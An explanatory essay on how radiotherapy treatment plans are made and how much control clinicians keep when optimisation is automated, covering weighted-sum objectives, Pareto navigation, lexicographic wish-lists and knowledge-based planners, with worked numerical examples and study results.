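# Clinician control and automated optimisation in radiotherapy treatment planning

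## How is a radiotherapy plan made, and where does a clinician decide?

Radiotherapy treats cancer, and occasionally other diseases, with ionising radiation. In its most common form, a linear accelerator directs X-rays at the patient from outside the body, either from a few fixed angles or continuously while it rotates, and movable metal leaves shape the beam. The radiation damages the DNA of tumour cells but also damages the healthy tissue it crosses, so somebody has to work out machine settings for each patient that give the tumour enough dose and the surrounding tissue as little as possible. The treatment plan consists of these settings and the dose distribution they should produce. Dose is measured in grays (Gy), and one gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue.

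People have long made these plans with a treatment planning system, software that calculates dose and searches for good settings. Newer software can run the whole process with little or no human input, in minutes or even under a second. Hospitals that adopt it have to decide whether clinicians should still steer the choice of plan or only approve the result. Radiotherapy is the main case for studying that decision because its automation is so advanced. *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation* describes several kinds of product already on the market and research on automating almost every step of the workflow.

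### One prostate case, from scan to treatment

In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) studied ten patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who needed radiation to the area where their prostate had been before surgery. Each patient's prescription was 66.6 Gy, split into 37 sessions (fractions) of 1.8 Gy.

The radiation oncologist, the doctor responsible for the treatment, first orders a planning CT scan and specifies how the patient should lie, what should hold him still, and whether he should arrive with a full bladder and an empty rectum. The oncologist then uses the scan to outline the tissue that may contain cancer cells, in this case the bed of the removed prostate. A safety margin around this tissue allows for small daily errors in position. In the Massachusetts cases the margin was 8 mm, but only 4 mm at the back, where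 the rectum lies. This tissue and its margin together form the target. The rectum, the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones are organs at risk, meaning healthy tissue near the target whose dose should stay low.

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out who is responsible for what in the United States. The oncologist may delegate the margin and the organ outlines, but must review all of them before approving the plan. Only the oncologist writes the prescription, and the oncologist should also give written dose limits for the organs. An established protocol can supply those limits in a standard case, but an unusual case, such as a second course of radiation to the same region, needs limits written for that patient.

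The planner, usually a dosimetrist (a specialist in designing dose distributions) and sometimes a medical physicist, then translates the doctor's instructions into a problem that software can solve, made up of constraints and objectives. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) distinguishes constraints, which the plan must meet, from objectives, which are pushed as far as possible in one direction. In the typical prostate formulation that Müller and colleagues give, the constraints keep the whole target between about 57 and 77 Gy, and the rectum and bladder below about 70 Gy. One objective is for the dose in the rectum and bladder to fall from the full prescription to zero within a centimetre. No X-ray beam can achieve this, so the optimiser gets as close as the other objectives allow.

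The planner runs the optimiser, looks at the result, changes an objective or its weight, and runs it again. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) describes a second, outer loop, in which the planner shows a plan to the physician and the physicist and revises it in response to their comments. According to Jafar and Jia, the inner loop takes hours, and the outer loop can extend planning for a complex case to days or longer.

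What happens when the goals conflict matters most for the question of control. Under the guideline, a planner who cannot meet the goals should agree a compromise with the oncologist and record it. Müller and colleagues describe a looser practice. Planners settle many intermediate questions with little or no input from the physician, who often sees the dose distribution for the first time when the plan comes up for approval. For a prostate case they put the physician's whole involvement at about seven minutes: two to coordinate with the planner and five to review a plan that usually passes at the first attempt. (This is an estimate from staff interviews and published averages. Nobody held a stopwatch.)

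Once the oncologist has accepted the plan, a medical physicist checks it. Physicists in most departments do not make routine external beam plans themselves, according to *Medical physicist should be a planner in the treatment planning process*, a published debate on whether they should. They check that the plan matches the prescription, uses the right scan, can physically run on the machine, and agrees to within 5% with an independent dose calculation. This is mainly a check of the plan's integrity, and Xia and colleagues leave the plan's quality, including the dose to each organ, as the oncologist's responsibility. At the clinic described in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, the record system blocks treatment until both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the plan. The radiation therapists who operate the machine then check the chart one last time and treat the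 patient.

### How clinicians read a dose distribution

A planning system divides the patient into roughly a million small cubes (voxels) and calculates a dose for each. Nobody can compare two plans voxel by voxel, so clinicians rely on the dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows what share of a structure receives at least each dose. Most of the numbers in planning studies are points on that curve. D98 is the dose that at least 98% of the structure receives, and D2 is the dose that the hottest 2% receives or exceeds. V65 is the share of the structure that receives 65 Gy or more.

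Suppose a target consists of 100 voxels of equal size, sorted from highest dose to lowest. The first two get 71 and 70 Gy, the fiftieth gets 67, the ninety-eighth gets 64, and the last two get 61 and 55. Then D2 is 70 Gy, D50 is 67 Gy and D98 is 64 Gy. Planners often combine the three into a homogeneity index, (D2 − D98)/D50, which is 0.09 here and would be zero if the dose were perfectly even.

The true maximum and minimum in this example are 71 and 55 Gy, but planners do not use them. *Comparison of 116 Radiosurgery Treatment Plans for Multi-Leaf and Cone Collimator* explains that the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements recommends the 2% and 98% doses instead, because single extreme voxels are unreliable. However, D98 would not change if the coldest voxel dropped from 55 Gy to 20 Gy. The histogram also discards location, so a cold spot at the edge of the target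 looks the same on the curve as one in the middle of the tumour.

Organs at risk have very lopsided histograms. *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* (Arberet, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 62 prostate cases with a prescription of 40 Gy, planned in Eclipse, a widely used commercial system. The rectum's D50 averaged 2.7 Gy and its D2 averaged 31.4 Gy. Half of the organ therefore received very little dose, while the most heavily irradiated 2%, presumably the part against the target, received more than three quarters of the prescription. The mean dose, 5.4 Gy, shows little of this difference. Two plans with the same mean can give that 2% quite different doses, so a clinician who wants to protect it has to specify a goal for D2 or a similar measure.

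### Why one weight can change the best plan

An optimiser needs a single number to minimise, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum. For the prostate case with three structures (target, rectum and bladder) it looks like this:

$$F(x) = w_T f_T(x) + w_R f_R(x) + w_B f_B(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of beam intensities, about ten thousand numbers in a typical problem. Each $f$ is a penalty for one structure, and each $w$ is the weight that says how much the penalty counts. A common penalty adds up squared misses:

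$$f_s(x) = \sum_{i \in s} (d_i - p_s)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the dose that voxel $i$ receives and $p_s$ is the desired dose. *Generating Pareto optimal dose distributions for radiation therapy treatment planning* (2019) sets the desired dose to the prescription for the target and to zero for every organ.

Suppose only four plans are possible, with the invented penalties below. Lower numbers are better, and bold marks the lowest total for each set of weights.

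| Plan | Target penalty | Rectum penalty | Bladder penalty | Total, weights 3, 1, 1 | Total, weights 3, 3, 1 | Total, weights 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 5 | **16** | 32 | 26 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | **26** | 30 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 35 | **25** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 36 | 38 |

With the first set of weights, plan A ranks first because it treats the target best. Raising the rectum weight from 1 to 3 puts plan B first, and raising the bladder weight instead puts plan C first. The patient and the four plans are the same in all three cases.

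Plan B has a lower penalty than plan D for all three structures, so there is no reason to treat anyone with D, and no set of positive weights would make D the best plan. Plans A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, which means that switching from any of them to another plan can improve one goal only by worsening another. For a real patient, the number of such plans is unlimited. *Generating Pareto optimal dose distributions* reports using 1,200 sets of weights for each of 70 prostate patients to produce 84,000 plans.

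The anatomy makes the conflict unavoidable. As *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* points out, the rectum lies close to the prostate target and partly overlaps it, and clinicians sometimes accept a lower target dose to protect it. Consider a voxel in the overlap. As part of the target it should get 66.6 Gy, and as part of the rectum it should get zero. If the optimiser could set that voxel's dose on its own, the weighted sum would be lowest at

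$$d = 66.6 \times \frac{w_T}{w_T + w_R}$$

Equal weights give 33.3 Gy, which is useless for both purposes. Weighting the target nine times as heavily as the rectum gives 59.9 Gy, and weighting it ninety-nine times as heavily gives 65.9 Gy. This elevenfold increase in the weight raises the dose by 6 Gy, which a planner could not have guessed from the weight itself.

Better medical knowledge would help, but it would not remove the choice. Craft imagines models that reliably predict, from a dose distribution, the probability of controlling the tumour and of causing each complication. Somebody would still have to decide whether a higher chance of cure is worth a higher chance of injury, which Craft regards as subjective and dependent on the patient's preferences. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) gives a small example in which two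 language models received the same request for one patient, with goals that no plan could meet together. The models made different trade-offs, and the paper describes both plans as clinically reasonable.

In the weighted-sum method, positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal plan, but they can reach every such plan only if the problem is convex, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. For example, three plans might have penalties of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) for two organs. The third is a Pareto-optimal compromise, but one of the other two always has a lower weighted total, whatever the weights. Goals such as "no more than 10% of the stomach above 40 Gy" make the problem non-convex in theory. Craft thinks this seldom matters in practice, because the physics of the beams forces most workable plans to meet such a goal in much the same way.

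### Five points of human control

A person can influence the plan at five points, and the conventional workflow spreads them over several people.

1. **Setting goals.** The oncologist decides what dose the target should get and which organ limits apply.
2. **Setting weights.** The planner decides how much each goal counts against the others. *Prescription Value-Based Automatic Optimization of Importance Factors in Inverse Planning* describes manual trial and error as the most common method, and a slow one.
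3. **Choosing among plans.** In practice the planner does this too, by discarding most attempts and showing the oncologist one.
4. **Editing a plan.** The planner repairs details of a nearly finished plan. Craft mentions planners who spend hours trying to cool a single hot spot without spoiling the rest.
5. **Approving or rejecting.** The oncologist accepts the plan for treatment or sends it back, and the physicist signs off its technical side.

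The oncologist therefore decides at the first and last points, while someone else makes most of the value judgements in between. Craft wrote of American practice in 2013 that physicians "merely approve a plan as the last step". This still gives them some control, since a rejection sends the planner back to work. But a reviewer who sees only one plan can compare it only with the stated limits. In the invented example above, plan D might satisfy every limit, and the reviewer could not know that plan B existed. This happens with real patients. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of RTOG-0126, a prostate cancer trial, in which 9.1% of patients received plans with complication risks 10% higher than better planning would have given them.

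An international technical report on medical devices, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, similarly describes a device's autonomy through four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. A device can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another, so readers can tell little from the word "automated" alone about what the clinician still has to do.

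Even advocates of automation want people to keep making decisions at some of the five points. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a debate between two medical physicists (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), Cardenas argues for systems that minimise human intervention, but people would still define the intent and the constraints, and clinical teams would still approve the plan. Cardenas wants to replace the repeated tuning of objectives and weights for each patient with templates that set out the clinic's intent in advance. Somebody would still set the weights, once for a whole class of patients, and the person approving an individual plan may never have seen them.

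### Control and transparency are separate properties

Controllability is how far a clinician can change the trade-offs in a plan deliberately and predictably. A planner is opaque if nobody can tell from its settings or output why it made a trade-off. A transparent planner is not necessarily easy to control, nor is an opaque one necessarily hard to control.

The weighted sum is about as transparent as an optimiser can be, since every priority is a visible number, but it is still hard to control. *RadOncGym* (2026) is a software framework in which automated agents tune planning weights. The agents are instructed to treat weights as relative priorities, not doses. Because the weights' effects interact through the patient's anatomy, an agent should infer a weight's effect from the results of earlier changes, and should not assume that raising it will steadily improve its own measure or leave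 the others unchanged. Human planners learn by experience that weights behave this way.

The planner that Arberet and colleagues built is a chain of neural networks that turns a scan and contours into machine settings in under a second. Nobody can point to the setting that made it favour the bladder over the rectum, but a user can request extra sparing for each organ by entering a number. Over the 62 validation cases, requesting more bladder sparing lowered the bladder dose with very little effect on the rectum, and the reverse held for the rectum. The dose in the target also became less even. These results are enough to show that an opaque planner can have working controls, but they are limited. They are averages over all patients, calculated with the system's own approximate dose model, whereas a clinician needs to predict the effect in one patient. Arberet and colleagues themselves describe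 the feature as only partly explored.

The main kinds of automated planner differ in which of the five points they leave open. Multicriteria optimisation calculates a set of Pareto-optimal plans and lets a person move between them. A calibrated template fixes the trade-offs in advance. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, an operator explores the trade-offs with sliders to calibrate the software, which then plans prostate cases automatically. Knowledge-based planning predicts achievable doses from earlier plans and turns them into objectives for the new patient. Dose prediction estimates the full three-dimensional dose, which other software must still convert into machine settings. The pipeline in *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) both predicts the dose and converts it, producing a plan from the scan, prescription and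 contours in a median of 15.2 minutes. End-to-end learned planners such as Arberet's skip conventional optimisation, and language-model agents operate the planning software in place of a human planner.

| Kind of planner | Goals | Weights | Choice among plans | Editing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicriteria optimisation | Person | Software varies them | Person | Person | Person |
| Calibrated template | Person, in advance | Person, in advance | None: one plan | Person, if needed | Person |
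| Knowledge-based planning | Person prescribes; software predicts organ goals | Software or person | Usually one plan | Person | Person |
| Dose prediction plus optimisation | Person prescribes; software predicts the dose | Software | Usually one plan | Person, if needed | Person |
| End-to-end learned planner | Largely fixed by the training plans | Fixed in training; some have organ controls | Usually one plan | Person, in separate software | Person |
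| Language-model agent | Person, partly in words | Software | Software | Person, by request | Person |

A clinic can depart from these default designs. Arberet and colleagues suggest, for example, that their automated planner's output could be the starting point for manual refinement in special cases. A human planner would then adjust objectives and weights by hand again, but starting from a better draft.

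## How can a clinician choose between trade-offs directly?

In multicriteria optimisation, the user moves sliders instead of guessing weights, and watches the dose distribution change until the compromise looks right. Eclipse and RayStation, another widely used planning system, both offer it.

### From objectives to sliders

The planner first decides which requirements are constraints and which are objectives. Craft's rule is that only non-negotiable requirements should be constraints. If the constraints are too strict, no plan can meet them, and if they are too loose, the software computes plans that nobody would use. The distinction between constraints and objectives is less firm in practice. In the gastric cancer study *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, the planner took the organ limits from national guidelines and,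 when no plan could meet them all, relaxed the limits that were hardest to meet, so some trade-offs were made before anyone used the sliders.

The software then calculates the set of Pareto-optimal plans, usually by minimising the weighted sum many times with different weights. The set can be small. Müller and colleagues used about four plans per objective in RayStation, or 36 for nine objectives. Eclipse calculates three per objective plus one (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025, *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*). Eclipse also needs a reasonable starting plan, and it builds the set around that plan.

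A few dozen plans are enough because the software can blend them. Dose adds up: half the beam intensities of one plan plus half those of another deliver half of each dose. If $D$ is the matrix that converts beam intensities $x$ into voxel doses $d$, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

$$D(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2) = \lambda d_1 + (1-\lambda)d_2$$

The software can therefore show a blended plan's dose immediately by averaging the doses of the original plans, without running the optimiser again. This also works for three or more plans, as long as their shares add up to one.

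Each objective has a slider. When the user moves one, the software solves a small optimisation problem to find the blend that fits the request, then updates the dose distribution and the other sliders. The user can also clamp a slider to protect gains already made. Clamping one slider makes part of the others' ranges unreachable, which RaySearch's *MULTI-CRITERIA OPTIMIZATION IN RAYSTATION* shows in grey.

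### Four invented plans

Suppose a prostate patient has a prescription of 60 Gy and the four plans below. The last column is the difference between the hottest and the coldest voxel in the target, so a smaller number means a more even dose.

| Plan | Mean rectum dose | Mean bladder dose | Dose gap within the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 Gy | 20 Gy | 5 Gy |
| 2 | 19 Gy | 21 Gy | 9 Gy |
| 3 | 25 Gy | 15 Gy | 8 Gy |
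| 4 | 22 Gy | 22 Gy | 10 Gy |

Plan 2 is better than plan 4 in every column, so plan 4 is dominated and does not belong in the set. Someone comparing plan 4 only with plans 1 and 3 might have kept it, since it spares the rectum better than either. A doctor could justify choosing plan 2 for a man with inflammatory bowel disease, whose rectum may tolerate radiation poorly, and plan 3 for a man who already has bladder trouble.

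An equal blend of plans 2 and 3 gives a mean dose of 22 Gy to the rectum and 18 Gy to the bladder, because the blend's mean doses are exactly the averages of the two plans' mean doses. The dose gap within the target is at most 8.5 Gy, and is smaller if the two plans have their hot and cold spots in different places.

Without a clamp on the rectum dose, the bladder slider goes down to 15 Gy, which is plan 3. If the doctor clamps the mean rectum dose at 22 Gy, the slider stops at 18 Gy, because a larger share of plan 3 would exceed that limit. If the doctor tightens the clamp to 20 Gy, the slider stops at 20 Gy. In this region, each gray spared in the rectum adds a gray to the lowest achievable bladder dose, and the doctor sees this trade-off before committing to a plan.

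### Why the plan can get worse after the choice

The plans that a doctor navigates are usually idealised maps of beam intensity, which a linear accelerator has to build up from a limited number of openings between its metal leaves. Blending plans that already consist of openings does not avoid this limit, because the blend needs every opening from every plan in it, and the treatment soon takes too long. Similarly, Craft gives the example of two five-beam plans whose average may need ten beams.

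Most systems therefore let the user navigate first and convert the result into machine settings afterwards. In RayStation, a further optimisation called dose mimicking searches for machine settings that give a dose as close as possible to the navigated dose, though some difference usually remains. RayStation also uses a quick dose calculation for the Pareto set and a more accurate one at the end, which can change the dose values again.

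Kyroudi, Petersson and colleagues (2016), in *Discrepancies between selected Pareto optimal plans and final deliverable plans*, warned that differences between the plan a clinician selects with the sliders and the final deliverable plan could compromise the clinical choice. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (2012) had already noted that such differences can bring back the cycle of revising and rechecking that navigation was supposed to remove.

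Recent measurements suggest that the differences are mostly small. Among ten patients with cancer of the oropharynx (the middle part of the throat), Howard and colleagues found that conversion changed mean organ doses by no more than 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by no more than 1.8 Gy. But in one patient the 1.8 Gy change put the spinal canal and its safety margin over their limit, so the planner had to start again. It seems unwise to navigate right up to the limit for an organ in which a small overdosed spot can do serious harm.

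One remedy is to navigate among plans that the machine can already deliver and to limit how many of them are blended. Müller and colleagues used a research version of RayStation that works on deliverable plans.

### Physicians at the sliders

Craft argued that physicians should do the navigating because they are best qualified to make the trade-off. The pilot by Müller and colleagues, including Craft, tested whether physicians could do it. It included the ten prostate patients described earlier and twelve patients with brain tumours. The hospital had already treated all 22 with plans that dosimetrists had made using multicriteria optimisation. The pilot therefore compared physicians with dosimetrists as navigators, and provides little evidence on whether navigation is better than the older method of adjusting weights.

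For each patient, the researchers calculated a new set of plans from a template, keeping the original beam angles. A physician who had treated the patient then used sliders to navigate the set, without access to the earlier plan. Prostate cases had an average of nine sliders and brain cases fifteen.

Navigation took the physicians an average of 10 minutes for a prostate case and 16 for a brain case. With practice, the averages fell to 7 and 15 minutes in the second half of the cases. For a prostate case, 7 minutes is also the estimated time a physician spends on conventional planning. For a brain case, Müller and colleagues estimate that time at 20 to 25 minutes and so report a saving of about 30%. That figure is rough because they timed only the navigation. The estimated saving for planners was larger, at up to about 20 minutes for a prostate case and 55 for a brain case.

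The physicians chose differently. Their prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to 65 Gy or more, but covered the target slightly less well. Their brain plans gave higher doses to both the tumour and the brainstem. In one brain case, the physician prioritised target coverage over the brainstem limit, which a dosimetrist would usually have treated as fixed.

Two weeks later the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not done any of the planning, also rated the prostate plans.

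| Cases and reviewer | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, planning physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, planning physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The planning physicians thus preferred the dosimetrists' plans to their own by 12 to 5. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it is weak evidence that the physicians' plans were worse and no evidence that they were better. The physicians considered every plan acceptable.

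Müller and colleagues think that experienced dosimetrists had learned what their doctors like. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the dosimetrists could rewrite the objectives for each patient, while the physicians had little training and had to work with a mostly fixed template. The second physician's votes suggest a third explanation, that preferences between two good plans are not very stable. The pilot cannot separate these explanations because only one planning physician took part for each case.

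### Interaction and trust in brachytherapy

Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, asked clinicians about trust as well as preference. They worked with staff at the Alfred hospital in Australia on low-dose-rate prostate brachytherapy, in which a surgeon permanently implants radioactive seeds in the prostate using needles. The plan specifies where each seed goes. Seven professionals (oncologists, physicists and radiation therapists) took part in each of two rounds, and the results also include a pilot session with an oncologist from the research team.

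The first round used the standard treatment, which irradiates the whole gland. Participants judged a manual and an automatic plan without knowing how either was made. The pilot oncologist strongly criticised the automatic plan because its seeds were not symmetrical, and the other participants agreed that symmetry mattered. Their reasons were partly aesthetic and partly practical, since surgeons find a symmetrical pattern easier to remember and so place the implant faster and with fewer mistakes. The objection revealed a goal that nobody had given the optimiser. The researchers then changed the software to produce more symmetrical plans, and most users ranked these higher.

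The second round moved to focal therapy, an experimental approach that concentrates the dose where tumour cells are likely to be. Participants made one plan by hand, judged two automatic plans, and improved one of those with an interactive tool. The tool let them set a minimum predicted chance of tumour control and maximum doses for the urethra and rectum. They could also add, remove or move seeds, or lock the seeds they liked and let the optimiser rearrange the rest.

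By the end, seven of the eight participants preferred interactive optimisation for making focal plans. When they ranked the methods by trust, four put manual planning first, four put interactive planning first, and all eight put fully automatic planning last. One said, "I don't trust any black-box." They ranked automatic planning last although they had rated the better of its two plans about the same as the manual and interactive plans.

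Nobody used the function for locking seeds and re-optimising. The participants repaired plans by hand, so what they valued may have been the freedom to edit more than any influence over the optimiser. Using the tool also made some of them more favourable to focal therapy itself: three of the five who had at first preferred whole-gland treatment changed their minds. They had learned how such plans look, but had seen no new evidence on whether the treatment cures patients. Interaction can evidently raise trust without giving people better grounds for it. (With eight participants from one hospital, including a co-author, even the unanimous result needs repeating elsewhere.)

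### Choosing once for a whole protocol

Navigation takes staff time for every patient. A clinic can instead choose the trade-off once for a protocol (a standard treatment for one kind of case) and have software apply it to every patient on that protocol.

Lexicographic planning does this with a ranked list of goals. In Craft's example, the spinal cord must not receive more than 45 Gy. Within that constraint, the software first maximises the probability of controlling the tumour, and suppose it reaches 98%. It then minimises the mean lung dose while keeping the spinal cord below 45 Gy and tumour control at 97% or more. The one percentage point given up is called the slip factor, and it leaves the second step some room. In general, if $f_1^*$ is the best value found for the first goal and $\varepsilon$ is the slip, the second step is

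$$\text{minimise } f_2(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_1(d) \le f_1^* + \varepsilon$$

Lower goals follow in the same way, each bound by the results above it.

The slip factors determine much of the trade-off, even when the ranking stays the same. For example, a clinician might compare the four invented plans, without blending, and rank an even target dose first, the rectum second and the bladder third. The smallest dose gap within the target is 5 Gy. With a slip of 3 Gy, plans 1 and 3 remain candidates, and plan 1 wins because it is slightly better for the rectum. With a slip of 4 Gy, plan 2 also remains a candidate and wins. If the clinician then ranks the bladder above the rectum, plan 3 wins.

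Planners call the ranked list a wish-list. The best-known system that uses one is Erasmus-iCycle, developed in Rotterdam. *Fully automated VMAT treatment planning for advanced-stage NSCLC patients* reports that clinicians were already using it for prostate, head and neck, and cervical cancer. According to *Proof of concept of fully automated adaptive workflow*, the manufacturer Elekta has launched its own version as ElektaONE AutoPlanning. These systems generate a single Pareto-optimal plan for each patient, without anyone navigating between alternative plans.

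Whoever tunes a wish-list decides what kind of plan it produces for every patient planned with it. *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality* used two wish-lists with the same software, one to reproduce the clinic's manual plans and one to spare the organs more. The researchers tuned the lists on four patients and then applied them to the other twenty.

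Such tuning is normally trial and error. Wheeler, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Utilisation of Pareto navigation techniques*, replaced much of it with sliders. For one prostate patient at Velindre Cancer Centre in Cardiff, a physicist calculated about five plans with different weights for a group of related goals, then used a slider to move between them and choose the best compromise. The software stored the chosen weight, and the physicist went on to the next group. The whole calibration took 15 such navigations on that patient, after an oncologist had advised on priorities. The physicist also revised the goals twice after seeing results for nine other patients, for example to add limits for the bowel.

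Stored weights alone would not carry the compromise over to new anatomy, for the reasons given in the first section. The software therefore keeps adjusting the objectives while it plans. It sets each organ goal slightly below the dose just achieved, so that there is always something left to improve. It also rescales each weight so that the objective's contribution to the total penalty approaches a set value:

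$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{current}} \times \frac{\text{target contribution}}{\text{current contribution}}$$

In ten further patients, the median mean rectum dose was 25.1 Gy with the automatic plans and 27.5 Gy with the earlier manual ones. The manual plans came from a different planning system, so Wheeler and colleagues present the result as a sign that the method works and leave a fair comparison to later studies.

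*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* is a stronger test because it used 20 new patients at each of two outside hospitals and the same planning system for both kinds of plan. The Cardiff team calibrated the software separately for each hospital, this time moving several sliders at once. The automatic plans lowered the mean rectum dose by 3.7 Gy at one hospital and 1.8 Gy at the other, but the high dose fitted the shape of the target somewhat less closely. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at each hospital compared the plans blind and preferred the automatic one for 31 of the 40 patients. The paper's list of contributions shows that these four reviewers had also taken part in the calibration, so their choices show that the software reproduced preferences they had already expressed. Other oncologists might not share those preferences.

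*Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves out navigation altogether. It calculates a Pareto set for each patient and always picks the plan that gives every objective equal emphasis. Further optimisation then corrects problems caused by the conversion, such as the excess dose that regularly appeared in the middle of whole-pelvis plans. In a ten-month pilot, dosimetrists used the software for 41 patients and spent a median of ten minutes improving each plan. They complained most often about hot spots inside organs at risk. Equal emphasis still depends on someone's choice of objectives, since adding a second one for the rectum would give the rectum more influence.

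### What a choice for the group leaves out

A protocol can adapt to a new patient's anatomy while keeping the preference it was calibrated for. The Cardiff team tested this with two calibrations, one of which compromised the target dose to spare the rectum. Switching between them changed the mean rectum dose by 7.4 Gy in the patient used for calibration and by an average of 8.7 Gy in nine others.

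None of these planners takes account of the patient's medical history or wishes. The man with bowel disease and the man with bladder trouble would get the same compromise unless somebody intervened. *Multi-institutional evaluation* acknowledges that a single protocol assumes the same balance is best for every patient, which may be false, and recommends testing the protocol against navigation for each patient.

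A fixed ranking can also ignore how much one goal must worsen to improve another. A lexicographic planner may use up its whole slip for a tiny improvement in the next goal, because the method doesn't include a check on whether the exchange is worthwhile. The Cardiff team make a similar point about calibration, noting that a slightly worse fit to the target may be acceptable if it spares the rectum 0.5 Gy, but not if it spares 0.05 Gy. These trade-offs differ between patients. When Howard and colleagues applied one order of priorities to ten patients, the achievable organ sparing varied widely.

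Craft reports the opposing argument that fixed standards promote quality and reproducibility. I find this argument stronger given the physician pilot, in which the same doctor often preferred a different plan two weeks later. Individual choice is worth its drawbacks only if the choices reflect differences between patients. Navigation is probably most useful when a doctor can state, before touching a slider, a specific reason why a patient's plan should depart from the standard compromise.

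### The limits of navigation

Adding goals means more plans to calculate or a more crowded screen. The Cardiff interface calculates a plan for every combination of settings, so four goals with five settings each require 625 plans, and four goals are about the practical maximum. RayStation and Eclipse avoid this by blending plans, but their screens become crowded. Howard and colleagues set up 15 objectives but used only nine sliders. In *Evaluation of bi-objective treatment planning for high-dose-rate prostate brachytherapy*, Maree, Luong and colleagues reduced the problem to two objectives, target coverage and organ sparing. The trade-offs are then much easier to survey, but somebody has to decide beforehand how sparing one organ compares with sparing another.

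Even a full set of sliders gives the clinician only coarse control. Müller and colleagues point out that one slider per organ cannot reliably remove a hot spot from a particular place, and lowering the slider may change the dose elsewhere in the same organ.

Howard and colleagues needed 27 minutes on average to navigate a head and neck case, or 40 minutes including calculating the plans. They consider this too long to do for every patient with their current resources, and suggest keeping navigation for complex cases, such as a second course of radiation. Huang and colleagues also name dosimetrists' lack of training as an obstacle to using navigation.

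The sliders can also misrepresent what is possible. Howard and colleagues calculated the plan set ten times for one patient with identical settings. The dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles appeared achievable in seven runs and unachievable in three, possibly because the optimiser involves some randomness. A doctor using one of those three sets would have given up on a limit that another run could meet.

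The chosen plan also depends on who moves the sliders. Craft expected planners to stop at a plan that met the stated goals, whereas a physician might have gone on to a different compromise. Howard and colleagues cite a second prostate study in which oncologists, like those in Massachusetts, gave up more target coverage to protect the rectum than other staff did. But they also cite a head and neck study in which oncologists agreed about plan quality no more with one another than with physicists. Having a physician move the sliders therefore does not establish which compromise is right.

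Müller and colleagues propose a division of labour that would ease several of these problems. A system trained on earlier plans would supply the template, the beam angles and a good starting point, and the physician would make small adjustments with only a few sliders.

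## How does a learned planner produce a plan by itself?

A learned planner takes its choices from earlier plans, or from a score it was trained to raise, whereas a wish-list or calibrated template contains choices that somebody wrote down. The four main designs (knowledge-based planning, dose prediction, reinforcement learning and end-to-end planning) replace progressively more of the conventional workflow. All four fix most of the trade-off between organs before the patient arrives, but each fixes it in a different place.

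### Knowledge-based planning

RapidPlan, the knowledge-based planner in Eclipse, learns from a library of plans that a clinic has accepted. It needs at least 20 plans, according to *Dosimetry and efficiency comparison of knowledge-based and manual planning*. For each plan, the software records where the organs lie in relation to the target and the beams, and how much dose they received. It then uses a new patient's anatomy to predict a range of achievable dose-volume histograms for each organ.

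*Evaluation of an Automated Proton Planning Solution* explains that RapidPlan divides an organ into four regions. One lies outside the beams and gets only scattered radiation, one gets only what leaks through the closed metal leaves, and one overlaps the target and gets roughly the target's dose. An optimiser can change little in these three, so RapidPlan uses the average histogram from the library, with the standard deviation as the upper and lower bounds. The fourth region lies in the open beam, where a planner has much more influence. There, RapidPlan relates anatomy to dose using regression and principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few numbers.

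As *Performance of a Knowledge-Based Model for Optimization of Volumetric Modulated Arc Therapy* describes, the software then places an objective just below the predicted range. The optimiser's target is therefore always slightly lower than what appears achievable from the library. Planning then proceeds conventionally, with the objectives and their weights (which Eclipse calls priorities) in a list that the planner can edit.

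The library records doses but not the reasons for them. In one rectal cancer case in *A dosimetric evaluation of knowledge‐based VMAT planning with simultaneous integrated boosting*, the original planner had accepted a higher bladder dose to spare the heads of the thigh bones, and RapidPlan balanced the two more evenly. That was an improvement if the planner had simply pushed too hard on one objective, but a mistake if the patient had a bad hip, and RapidPlan had no information to distinguish these possibilities.

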